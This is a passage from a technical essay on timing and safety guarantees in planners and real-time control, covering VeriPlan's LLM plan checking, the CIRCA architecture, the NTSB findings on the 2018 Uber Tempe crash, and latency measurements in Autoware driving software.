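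These proofs establish that any answer produced is correct, but none of them guarantees a limit on the running time. Abdulaziz and Kurz stopped the solver after 30 minutes in their tests, and a search that is stopped early does not show that no plan exists.

### Language-model plans and the user's own rules

A language model can write a plan from an ordinary request, with no formal model of the world for a validator to use. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) gets the missing rules from the user. GPT-4 writes the plan and extracts rules from the user's request, then the user confirms or corrects each rule and sets how strictly it applies. A model checker reports any rules the plan breaks, and GPT-4 tries again, up to three attempts in total.

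In one of the test problems, a counsellor must take three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. In the solution, the counsellor brings one of them back to the waiting room. One participant said they had not thought of this until they saw the system's suggestions.

Twelve people tried the system in a 90-minute session. Each worked on two of three problems (the escort problem, cooking a dinner and scheduling a week) and used four versions of the system in random order: the full system, one without sliders, one without rule review, and GPT-4 alone. After using each version, they rated it in questionnaires on a seven-point scale. The full system scored higher than GPT-4 alone for output quality (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the versions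 were equal. Ease of use ratings did not differ significantly.

Reviewing the rules mattered more than the sliders. Without the review, ratings fell significantly on the same three measures, and five participants gave up after one or two attempts because the system had misread their rules and they could not correct the errors. Without the sliders, only the usefulness rating fell significantly (p = 0.047).

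Lee and colleagues measured what people thought of the plans but do not report how many plans were correct. This matters because GPT-4 also translates both the rules and the plan into the model checker's language, so it can introduce errors that the check does not detect. The user approves an English version of each rule and does not see the formula. In one of the published templates, the rule "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" becomes a formula that requires a party at that time or later, so a party on Thursday would satisfy it. The sliders weaken the check further, because the system takes a random sample of the rules and is less likely to include those the user has marked as flexible.

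### Actions of uncertain length

Validators and rule checkers like these test a plan on the assumption that everything happens at its planned time. Suppose an instrument's warm-up takes 5 to 10 minutes, and a camera must start within 3 minutes after the warm-up ends. A plan that allows 7 minutes for the warm-up and starts the camera at minute 8 is valid. But if the warm-up takes 9 minutes, the camera starts before the warm-up ends.

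No other fixed time works either. Let E be the minute at which the warm-up ends and C the minute at which the camera starts. The requirement is

E ≤ C ≤ E + 3.

If the warm-up takes 10 minutes, C must be at least 10. If it takes 5, C can be at most 8. No time chosen in advance can satisfy both conditions. Starting at minute 8 works for any warm-up of 5 to 8 minutes, and no fixed time works for a wider range. If all durations between 5 and 10 minutes were equally likely, the plan would fail 40 per cent of the time.

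A plan is strongly controllable if the executive can fix all its start times in advance and still meet every limit, however long the uncertain actions take. The camera plan is not strongly controllable, but it would be if the camera could start up to 5 minutes after the warm-up, because starting it at minute 10 would then always work.

The executive can do better by waiting until the warm-up ends and then starting the camera. A plan is dynamically controllable if the executive can always meet the limits by choosing each start time using only what it has observed so far. The camera plan is dynamically controllable if the executive learns promptly that the warm-up has ended. A delay of 2 minutes still leaves a minute to spare.

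The plan fails if news that the warm-up has ended takes 4 minutes to reach the executive. After a 5-minute warm-up, the camera must start by minute 8, but the news arrives at minute 9. At minute 8 the executive cannot determine whether the warm-up ended 3 minutes ago or is still running, so neither starting the camera nor waiting is safe.

*Planning Robust Temporal Plans*, by Abdeddaïm, Asarin and colleagues, compares two ways to produce plans that adapt like this. Its example is a Mars rover that takes 2 to 4 units of time to capture each picture and cannot control how long. A planner called IxTeT represents the plan as a temporal network, a set of moments with minimum and maximum times between them. IxTeT marks the times that the rover cannot control and backtracks whenever the partial plan stops being dynamically controllable.

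The other program, UPPAAL-TIGA, treats the problem as a game. The rover chooses when to start each action, its surroundings determine when the action ends, and the program looks for a strategy that succeeds whatever the surroundings do. The resulting instructions specify whether the executive should wait or act for each state and clock reading. The number of states can explode, as in other model checking. The program also needs a fixed list of places and precomputed driving times between them, whereas IxTeT can relate driving time to distance directly.

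Dynamic controllability guarantees that the executive can meet the plan's time limits as long as every action stays within its stated range, so the guarantee doesn't cover a 12-minute warm-up. The executive must also be able to react at once, without asking the planner. If it needed a new plan when the warm-up ended, the planning time would count towards the 3 minutes, and neither a validator nor a proof of correctness limits how long planning takes. The Remote Agent's executive allowed for planning time by requesting plans that would start one to four hours later. The spacecraft could stay in standby indefinitely before its first plan and after a failed one, but the camera's 3-minute limit doesn't allow such a wait.

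## CIRCA: reactions scheduled before the plan runs

An executive can meet a 3-minute limit without waiting for the planner if the planner has already prepared every reaction the executive may need. Researchers at the University of Michigan built the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture (CIRCA) on this principle. Musliner's doctoral thesis, *Circa* (1993), presented it as a way to guarantee hard deadlines while using AI methods with unpredictable running times.

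CIRCA has three parts. A planner works out which reactions the machine needs and how often each must run. A scheduler looks for an order in which the processor can run them all on time. A separate real-time system then only repeats that schedule in a loop. In *World modeling for the dynamic construction of real-time control plans*, Musliner, Durfee and Shin (1995) compare the planner to the engineer who normally designs a real-time system. The engineer can take weeks over the design, because only the finished system has to meet deadlines.

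The test of CIRCA used a simulated robot arm that packs parts from a conveyor belt into a box. Each part waits at the end of the belt until the next one pushes it off, and the system fails if a part falls. An emergency light can come on at any moment, and the arm then has 30 seconds to press a button. If a part has an unfamiliar shape, the arm puts it on a table while the planner works out how to pack it.

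### The safety argument

Each reaction is a short routine that tests some conditions and acts if they hold. For example, one routine checks whether the gripper holds a rectangular part and, if so, places it in the box. The test takes at most 0.2 seconds and the action at most 2.5 seconds. The planner calculated that this routine must start at least once every 11.2 seconds for the arm to deal with each part before the next arrives.

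The planner finds these limits by building a model of the states the machine and its surroundings can reach. Events, such as the light coming on, can happen at any time. Other changes take a minimum time, such as the 30 seconds between the light and the failure. For each of these changes that leads to failure, the planner finds the shortest time T in which it can happen and chooses a reaction to prevent it.

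The reaction has to allow for bad luck. Suppose the light comes on just after the routine has read its sensors. The routine misses the light and has to wait for its next start, which may be a full period P after the last one. It then needs up to its worst-case execution time C to test and act. The planner therefore requires

P + C < T.

If this holds, the reaction always comes before the failure, so the planner can delete the failure from the model, along with any states reachable only through it. When no path to failure remains, the plan keeps the machine safe for as long as it runs.

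Some dangers need several reactions in a row. If the light comes on while the arm is carrying a part, the arm must halt, put the part on the table and press the button. The periods and execution times of all three routines must together fit within the 30 seconds.

The argument uses no probabilities, because the plan must handle every possible event, however unlikely. It also assumes that outside processes may take any length of time above their minimum, or never finish, so a plan cannot rely on them for safety. These assumptions could make the model enormous, but each reaction the planner chooses rules out many states. One version of the packing problem had more than 5,100 states. The planner examined 330 of them, and its final plan allowed only 158 to occur.

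### Fitting the reactions onto one processor

Suppose the hospital robot needs two reactions in a busy corridor. One watches for people stepping out of doorways and takes 0.5 seconds to detect someone and stop the robot. A collision can follow just over 1.7 seconds after a person steps out, so this reaction must start every 1.2 seconds, which uses about 42 per cent of the processor. The other reaction watches for objects on the floor and takes 0.6 seconds. The robot can hit an object just over 1.6 seconds after it comes into view, so the floor check must start every 1.0 seconds and uses 60 per cent. Together they need 102 per cent of the processor, which no schedule can provide, so the planner must change the plan.

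It might choose a corridor with doorways set farther back, where a person needs at least 3.4 seconds to reach the robot. The check for people then needs to start only once every 2.9 seconds, and the total load falls to 77 per cent. This plan fails too, because CIRCA's real-time system cannot interrupt a routine once it has started. Whenever the robot checks for people between two floor checks, those two start at least 1.1 seconds apart, which is too long.

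Driving about 11 per cent slower in the original corridor works better. An object is then at least 1.8 seconds away when it comes into view, so the floor check needs to start only every 1.2 seconds. The two reactions can alternate, with each starting every 1.1 seconds. The load, calculated the same way, is 92 per cent, which is higher than in the plan that failed. A load above 100 per cent rules out a plan, but a plan with a lower load can still fail.

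Musliner and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed the rule that assigns periods. In one example, two reactions that took 10 and 100 milliseconds had to finish in sequence within half a second. Their first rule gave the short reaction a period of 35 milliseconds. The total load was under 60 per cent, but the short reaction could not run every 35 milliseconds while the long one occupied the processor for 100 milliseconds. They changed the rule so that every period is longer than the longest reaction.

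If the scheduler finds no order that works, the planner searches for other actions. It can also leave some reactions without a guarantee, or change the task, for instance by slowing the conveyor belt. The real-time system runs unguaranteed reactions in the time left over when a guaranteed routine's test shows that no action is needed. Because CIRCA schedules in advance, it can detect a shortage of processor time before the machine starts to move.

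### An aircraft with its landing gear up

The real-time system checks only the conditions that its routines test for, so it may not notice events that the planner did not expect. *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (Atkins and Durfee, 1997) studied this problem by connecting CIRCA to an F-16 fighter simulator. CIRCA flew the aircraft from take-off round a circuit and back to the runway. In the tests, the landing gear unexpectedly went up just after the aircraft began its final approach.

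They had the planner add routines that look for three kinds of state outside the plan. In a dead-end state, the aircraft is safe but the plan offers no way to reach the goal. A removed state is an unlikely one that the planner identified but left out because the scheduler could not fit in the reactions it needed. In an imminent-failure state, one known change leads to disaster, but the planner had classed the state as unreachable. For each kind, the learning program ID3 looked for a small set of sensor checks to distinguish those states from the expected ones.

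When one of these routines detects such a state, the real-time system sends the planner a full description of it. The planner first calculates every state that the aircraft could reach while planning is under way. It then builds a new plan that covers all of them, with a different goal if necessary. In this case, the new goal was to abandon the landing and fly another circuit.

| Run | What the planner's model contained | State detected | Result |
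|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No way for the gear to go up | None, detection off | Crashed on landing |
| 2 | The gear can go up | None, detection off | Flew straight on until it ran out of fuel |
| 3 | The gear can go up, with no action to lower it | Dead end | Flew circuits until it ran out of fuel |
| 4 | As in run 3 | Dead end | Landed, because the gear came down by itself |
| 5 | The gear can go up, and an action can lower it | Dead end | Lowered the gear on the next circuit and landed |
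| 6 | The gear is unlikely to go up, and lowering it is slow | Removed state | Lowered the gear on the next circuit and landed |
| 7 | No way for the gear to go up, but an action can lower it | Imminent failure | Lowered the gear on the next circuit and landed |

Both aircraft without detection crashed, and four of the five aircraft with detection landed. These seven runs demonstrate the mechanism but can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because Atkins and Durfee chose the fault and built the model to suit each case. Runs 3 and 4 differed only in whether the landing gear happened to come down.

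Run 7 is the most informative because the planner's model was wrong. The model had no transition that could raise the gear, so a plan that was safe under the model would have crashed the aircraft. The detection routine caught the error because the model included the gear's position and specified that landing with the gear up is fatal. If either had been missing, CIRCA could not have detected the danger. Atkins and Durfee exclude states with unmodelled features from the scope of their method.

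The aircraft also had enough time to recover. Atkins and Durfee assumed it was high enough, and far enough from the runway, for the planner to finish before a crash. They describe CIRCA's response to unplanned states as "coincidentally real-time", because nothing in the method ensured that the response would come in time.

### Schedules for a failed processor

A new plan can be ready immediately if the planner made it in advance. Atkins and colleagues used this approach to handle failures of the computer itself in CIRCA-II, a version that can schedule several processors and the communication links between them. An engineer lists the faults the system must tolerate, and the planner and scheduler prepare a plan for each.

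In their example, an aircraft with two processors must avoid collisions and stay on course. The two tasks use about 92 per cent of the combined capacity, so if one processor fails, they need 183 per cent of the other. The program that connects the planner and scheduler identifies collision avoidance as the most demanding task, so the planner replaces it with declaring an emergency, after which air traffic control keeps other aircraft away. The planner must also add a task for following the controllers' directions, and the new plan still needs 133 per cent of the remaining processor's capacity. The planner then drops the aircraft's own course-keeping and relies on those directions instead, which reduces the load to 67 per cent.

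The aircraft stores both plans before it needs them. When a processor fails, the system looks up the plan for that fault in a table, which takes a short and predictable time. Planning can take as long as necessary because it happens beforehand. However, a fault that nobody listed has no plan, and a combination of two listed faults needs its own entry.

The reduced plan also changes what the guarantee covers, because the model treats the airspace as clear once the aircraft has declared an emergency. Controllers and other pilots take time to respond, and CIRCA can schedule the aircraft's radio message but not their reactions. Atkins and colleagues published the plans and schedules without results from running them, because they had not finished the program that would execute schedules on several processors.

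### Checking plans with timed automata

The 1995 planner tracked time with simple calculations, which could go wrong if a plan returned to an earlier state. Suppose the emergency light comes on, the arm halts, and the plan then restarts it. The model returns to the state with the light on and the arm moving, where it again allows the full 30 seconds, although some of that time has passed. The arm could keep stopping and restarting until the deadline expired. Musliner and colleagues made the planner reject any plan with a loop made up only of actions, since such a loop achieves nothing.

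Timed automata handle elapsed time more generally, because their clocks can keep running as the model moves from state to state. In 2001 Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, at Honeywell, described a version of CIRCA that uses timed automata to check each unfinished plan as the planner builds it. The check includes a model of how the real-time system will execute the reactions. If the check finds an error, the planner uses the details to decide what to change. Musliner and Goldman's *Synthesis-Specific Verification* describes this combination as a key component of their approach. A validator that checks only finished plans can reject a faulty one, but it does not help the planner avoid the same mistake during its search.

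Goldman, Pelican and Musliner report in *A Loop Acceleration Technique to Speed Up Verification of Automatically-Generated Plans* that their verifier was usually efficient but performed extremely badly on some interacting loops of reactions. They added a method that recognises these loops and avoids working through them repeatedly. The work continued at least until 2018, when *HyCIRCA* (Goldman, Bryce and colleagues) reported to the US Air Force on verification for autonomous systems that combine software with physical machinery.

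### Errors in the model

A verified plan can still fail if the times in its model are wrong. In the plan that alternates the hospital robot's two reactions, the robot takes between 0.5 and 1.6 seconds to stop for a person, depending on when in the cycle the person appears. Suppose the planner assumed that a collision takes at least 1.7 seconds, but someone running can reach the robot in 1.5. The robot would then stop too late in about one such encounter in 11, and a tester who staged ten such encounters would have a 39 per cent chance of seeing no collision.

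An error in one routine's worst-case execution time can make other reactions too late. If a floor check once takes 0.8 seconds instead of 0.6, the next check for people starts 1.3 seconds after the last. The robot may then take 1.8 seconds to stop for someone it could hit after 1.7, even though the execution time given for the check for people was correct. CIRCA therefore needs computed bounds, not measured times, for every routine, including those that read sensors.

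The list of dangerous changes must also be complete. Atkins (1999), in *Plan Generation and Hard Real-Time Execution with Application to Safe, Autonomous Flight*, gives the example of an airliner near Sioux City, Iowa, on which parts of an engine broke off and cut all the hydraulic lines. Designers would have found this hard to foresee because the aircraft had backup systems and no such accident was on record. Atkins allows the model to omit some outside events, but not any that lead quickly to catastrophe. The aircraft's own actions must also work as described.

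Even when the model is correct, a reaction can rely on out-of-date sensor readings. Musliner and colleagues imagine a system that checks the doors of an empty building and then sets off demolition charges. Someone could walk in after the check and before the explosion. Their solution is to move the sensors far enough out that anyone beyond them cannot reach the building before the charges go off. If the explosion comes within a second of the check, and the designer is right that nobody can run faster than 10 metres a second, a ring of sensors 10 metres from the building is enough.

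Musliner and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on such assumptions, but argue that engineers design every control system for some expected environment, and that a system proven to work there is better than one without a proof. They compare CIRCA to a protocol that corrects all known kinds of transmission error, which is still worth using for vital data even though new kinds may appear.

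I find this a convincing reason to choose a scheduled system over an unscheduled one with the same knowledge of the world. It is less useful to an assessor who needs a failure rate, because the proof does not include the probability that its assumptions are wrong. CIRCA-II's guarantees may also be weaker than CIRCA's. If no plan fits the processor, the planner ignores states below a chosen probability and tries again, so the guarantees depend on the estimated probabilities as well as the times.

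### Whether the next plan arrives in time

Musliner and colleagues set no time limit for the planner, but each plan must keep the machine safe until the next one is ready, and the machine may change plans only in a state that both plans cover. The robot arm can put unfamiliar parts on the table and stop the conveyor when the table is full, and a mobile robot can halt and wait. In such cases a slow planner delays the work but doesn't cause an accident. They say CIRCA is unsuitable for a machine that cannot stay safe with a limited set of reactions.

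An aircraft cannot stop and wait, so Atkins proposed storing emergency plans that give the planner more time. For example, if bad weather closes the destination airport, the aircraft can turn away at once and fly a holding pattern while the planner searches for a route to another. Similarly, some driving software keeps a safe stopping manoeuvre ready in case no new plan arrives.

The stored plan may give the planner much more than a few seconds to work, but the planner still has a deadline. An aircraft in a holding pattern eventually runs out of fuel, as the one in run 3 did while it flew circuits. If the planner needs 40 minutes to find a new route and the aircraft has fuel for 30, the aircraft will crash even if every reaction on board runs on time. CIRCA-II did not limit the planner's running time, and Atkins left this for future work. *Deliberation Scheduling Strategies for Adaptive Mission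 Planning in Real-Time Environments* (Musliner, Goldman and Krebsbach, 2003) addresses how to schedule the planner's own work. A schedule can give the most urgent plan more of the available time, but it can't guarantee that a search with no known upper bound on its running time will finish by the deadline.

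## The Uber test-vehicle crash in Tempe, 2018

Driving software also needs a fallback action for dangers that its planner identifies too late. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 relied on a human operator as its fallback, and the operator was looking away from the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. Its findings appear in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

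The car was a Volvo XC90 with sensors and driving software added by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. The software did all the driving on routes Uber had already mapped, and the operator was there to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue at a place without a crosswalk. The road has a 45 mph speed limit. The car was in the right-hand lane, and she approached from its left.

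### From detection to impact

The software labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown). It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its label and location. For example, the goal for a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The planner changed the car's speed or direction only if an object's predicted path crossed the car's.

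Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 107 metres away. The car's records show the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
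| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Recognises the hazard and suppresses braking |
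| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Before the alert, the car slowed slightly for a planned right turn, not in response to Herzberg. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

### Why the predictions kept starting again

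The software needed at least two positions to determine whether an object was moving, but whenever it changed an object's label, it ignored all the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Herzberg was in the turning lanes 5.6 seconds before impact and had entered the left through lane by 3.9 seconds, so her positions showed that she was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier ones.

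Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had been stable long enough for the software to use some history, but it still predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. No label included the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed only if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

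The plan made 1.5 seconds before impact relied on the wrong prediction that Herzberg would stay still. Steering to the right would have taken the car safely past a stationary object, but she was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds the plan no longer worked.

### The one-second delay

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking at more than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. When the software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the hazard remained and the car could still avoid the collision within both limits, it braked. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without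 braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable concern. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed sudden braking.

However, the delay made successful braking very unlikely when the alarm was real. An emergency was, by definition, a situation that braking within the limits could not resolve. After another second at almost the same speed, the car would be even less able to stop in time, unless the obstacle had moved.

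The Uber car was travelling slightly faster than 40 mph, so it covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the one-second delay. The system did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, as the final report shows. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* incorrectly places the alert at the start of the delay.

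Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. The car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking because of the limit on how fast braking could increase, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking immediately within its limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber later adopted, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph.

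### Perception, planning, operator and company

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the perception software never labelled her correctly. The NTSB expects such mistakes in a system under development, so the rest of the system should have been able to handle them. A planner can detect that an object is moving across the road without identifying it.

The planning software discarded the pedestrian's history, did not include crossing the road among her possible goals, delayed its response by one second and did not brake hard unless this would prevent the collision. These failures were design decisions, so a search for coding errors would not have found them. The computer was fast enough, updating its prediction within a tenth of a second at one point, but the car missed its deadline for braking because the predictions were wrong for more than four seconds.

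The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, according to the NTSB. She looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and did not look up until about 1 second before it.

Uber depended heavily on her attention. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. The company had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. It had also set Volvo's automatic braking to switch off whenever the Uber software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands.

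### The probable cause and its critics

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed three contributing factors at Uber, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture: inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk after taking methamphetamine and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight of testing.

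Marc Green, an expert on how people interact with machines, thinks this puts too much weight on the operator. In *Death By Uber 4*, he agrees with most of the report's analysis but calls its conclusions "nothing short of astonishing". He argues that the report explains that people are very poor at monitoring reliable automation and then names the predictable result as the cause. The operator had completed the route 72 times without such a crash. Green also objects that the statement of causes does not mention the driving software, although the software failed in the same few seconds.

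Elsewhere in the report, the Board does criticise the software's predictions and its braking rules. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) quotes the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, who called the actions of both the software and the operator symptoms of a deeper problem, the company's ineffective safety culture. In *NTSB Finds Inadequate Safeguards in Place for Self-Driving Vehicle Testing Across U.S.*, NACTO, an association of city transport officials, praised the focus on systemic causes. Green's objection is therefore stronger against the wording of the probable cause than against the investigation as a whole. The wording still matters, because many people will read only the probable cause.

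Green also doubts that an attentive person would have avoided the crash, given the poor light, Herzberg's dark clothes and her unexpected position. The NTSB calculated that a driver leaving the bend 3.9 seconds before the impact could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds. That estimate seems cautious, because at the braking rate police measured, the car needed only about 21 metres to stop from 44 mph, which would have left the driver about 2.7 seconds to react.

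In a police visibility test four nights later, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 194 metres away. This shows that she was visible, but not that a driver at normal speed would have noticed her. An alert driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down considerably. An operator on her 73rd trip along the same route may well have reacted more slowly, even if she was looking at the road.

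### Checks that could have exposed the fault

To expose the fault, engineers would have needed a limit on the total time from first detecting an object to braking for it. A limit on the program's running time would not have exposed it, because the program was fast enough.

Under Uber's braking limits, a car travelling at 45 mph would cover about 26 metres while its braking increased to the permitted maximum and another 16 while it stopped, for a total of 42 metres. The car detected Herzberg at 107 metres, so it had a little over 3 seconds to start braking in time to stop before reaching her, but it took 5.4 seconds to plan even a gradual slowdown.

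Engineers could have found that the one-second delay was dangerous by adding up the times for each stage on paper. They could also have made the useful discovery that they could not calculate a maximum for the whole interval, because nothing limited how often the system could relabel an object and discard its history.

Tests with people crossing away from crosswalks would have been a more direct check. Uber already trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that imitated jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians on the road. It could have used the same dummies to test the driving software. But a dummy without a bicycle might not have revealed the fault, because the software could predict a crossing if it consistently labelled the dummy as a pedestrian. The test needed an object that was hard to label, such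 as a person pushing a bicycle, perhaps at night. All-pairs selection, which the Remote Agent's testers used, might have missed that combination.

Metamorphic testing, which compares a program's answers to related problems, would not have required finding the right combination. A tester could replay a recorded crossing and change only the object's label halfway through. A walking person does not stop because the label changes, so a prediction that switched from moving to stationary would reveal the fault.

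Ordinary driving was a much weaker test. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but an operator was always there to intervene, so a safe trip did not show that the software could have completed it without help.

Volvo's automatic braking could have acted as a runtime monitor. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than the Uber software recognised the hazard. In the successful cases, slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to walk clear.

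The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash scenario on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

No outside body had to approve Uber's tests. Arizona did not require an application for testing with an operator in the car, and IEEE Spectrum reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice. The federal road safety agency had made safety assessments voluntary. The NTSB recommended that the agency require developers to submit them, and that it evaluate them.

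### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had made several changes to the software:

- An object keeps its history when its label changes.
- A pedestrian can have the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- The car no longer waits a second before emergency braking.
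- It brakes hard even if this can only reduce the force of the impact.
- Its braking can increase four times as fast.

Uber also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. It again put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. A new safety department took over operator training.

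At investigators' request, Uber ran sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This suggests that the changes corrected the known fault, but Uber ran the test itself and already knew what had gone wrong. The test also does not show how the software would handle a different object that it could not identify.

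Uber also said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but its evidence came from driving at up to 25 mph. At 45 mph the software would have less time to confirm a hazard at a given distance, so false alarms might be more common.

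## Missed deadlines and fail-safe manoeuvres in driving software

Uber's software updated its predictions fast enough, but nothing limited the total time from first detecting an object to braking for it. Much of the research on that delay uses Autoware, an open-source driving system. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, a July 2026 survey by Yano and Azumi, describes Autoware as increasingly the common benchmark for studies of timing in driving software.

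### From a laser scan to the brakes

Autoware runs on ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, in which many small routines exchange messages. Each routine, known as a callback, starts when a timer fires or a message arrives. A lidar (laser scanner) typically measures the car's surroundings ten times a second, and each scan passes through four stages:

1. Perception finds objects in the scan and tracks them from one scan to the next. A 100-millisecond timer drives it.
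2. Prediction estimates where each object will go.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the car.
4. Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands, on a 30-millisecond timer.

A parallel chain of callbacks estimates the car's own position, with a deadline of 20 milliseconds, and joins the first chain at planning.

End-to-end latency is the time from a sensor reading to a command that depends on it. Data freshness is the age of the reading when a stage uses it. *Optimizing Logical Execution Time Model for Both Determinism and Low Latency* (2023) defines a worst-case measure for each. Reaction time is the longest delay between an event and the response to it, and data age is the longest time a reading keeps influencing the system.

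Every stage can meet its own limit while the car acts on old data. Suppose perception, prediction and planning each start every 100 milliseconds and take 90, so they always finish before their next start. Control starts every 30 milliseconds and takes 5. Each stage reads the newest result available when it starts. If each result arrives 5 milliseconds after the next stage has started, it has to wait for the start after that:

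| Stage | Wait before starting (ms) | Start (ms after the scan) | Finish (ms after the scan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 95 | 95 | 185 |
| Prediction | 95 | 280 | 370 |
| Planning | 95 | 465 | 555 |
| Control | 25 | 580 | 585 |

The first command based on the scan leaves after 585 milliseconds, including 310 milliseconds when the data was waiting. The next plan is not ready until 655 milliseconds, so the controller uses the old plan twice more and sends the last command based on this scan at 645 milliseconds. By then a car travelling at 40 mph has moved 11.5 metres. If a pedestrian stepped out just after the previous scan, almost another 100 milliseconds would have passed before they appeared in this one.

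Small changes in running time can have a large effect on latency. If the first three stages each took 80 milliseconds instead of 90, every result would arrive just before the next stage started, and the first command would leave after 375 milliseconds. Computation would be 30 milliseconds shorter, but latency would fall by 210. Similarly, a slightly slower stage can add a full 100 milliseconds to the latency while still meeting its own deadline.

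Planning also combines data from several sensors, and some of the data may be older than the rest. If a camera image is 50 milliseconds older than the lidar scan, a car travelling at 40 mph moves 0.9 metres between the two, and a parked car may appear to be in two places.

### Latency on a real vehicle

He and Shi (2025), in *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, timed Autoware on a full-size automated vehicle with a lidar and seven cameras, in five runs of ten minutes. Their figures, in milliseconds, leave out the time the sensors take to capture data and the time the brakes take to respond:

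| Stage | Mean | 99th percentile | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing sensor data | 91 | 158 | 250 |
| Finding the car's position | 31 | 91 | 260 |
| Perception | 281 | 521 | 515 |
| Planning | 119 | 267 | 392 |
| Total | 522 | 1,037 | 1,418 |

The mean time was 522 milliseconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels 9.3 metres. Moving data between programs took 369 of those milliseconds, more than twice as long as the computation.

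Apart from rounding, the totals for slow cases are the sums of the figures above them, so they describe a scan that is unusually slow at every stage. A scan that is slow in perception need not be slow in planning, so the true 99th percentile for the total is probably below 1,037. One of the perception figures must also be wrong, because they show the slowest run as faster than the 99th percentile. The mean is more reliable, but it comes from one vehicle.

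Laboratory benchmarks give much lower figures. In *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025), a simulated version of Autoware always took less than 100 milliseconds from the lidar to the program that estimates collisions, and less than 25 with improved scheduling. That path stops before planning and control, and the simulation does not process real scans, so the result helps compare schedulers but does not show how quickly a car would react.

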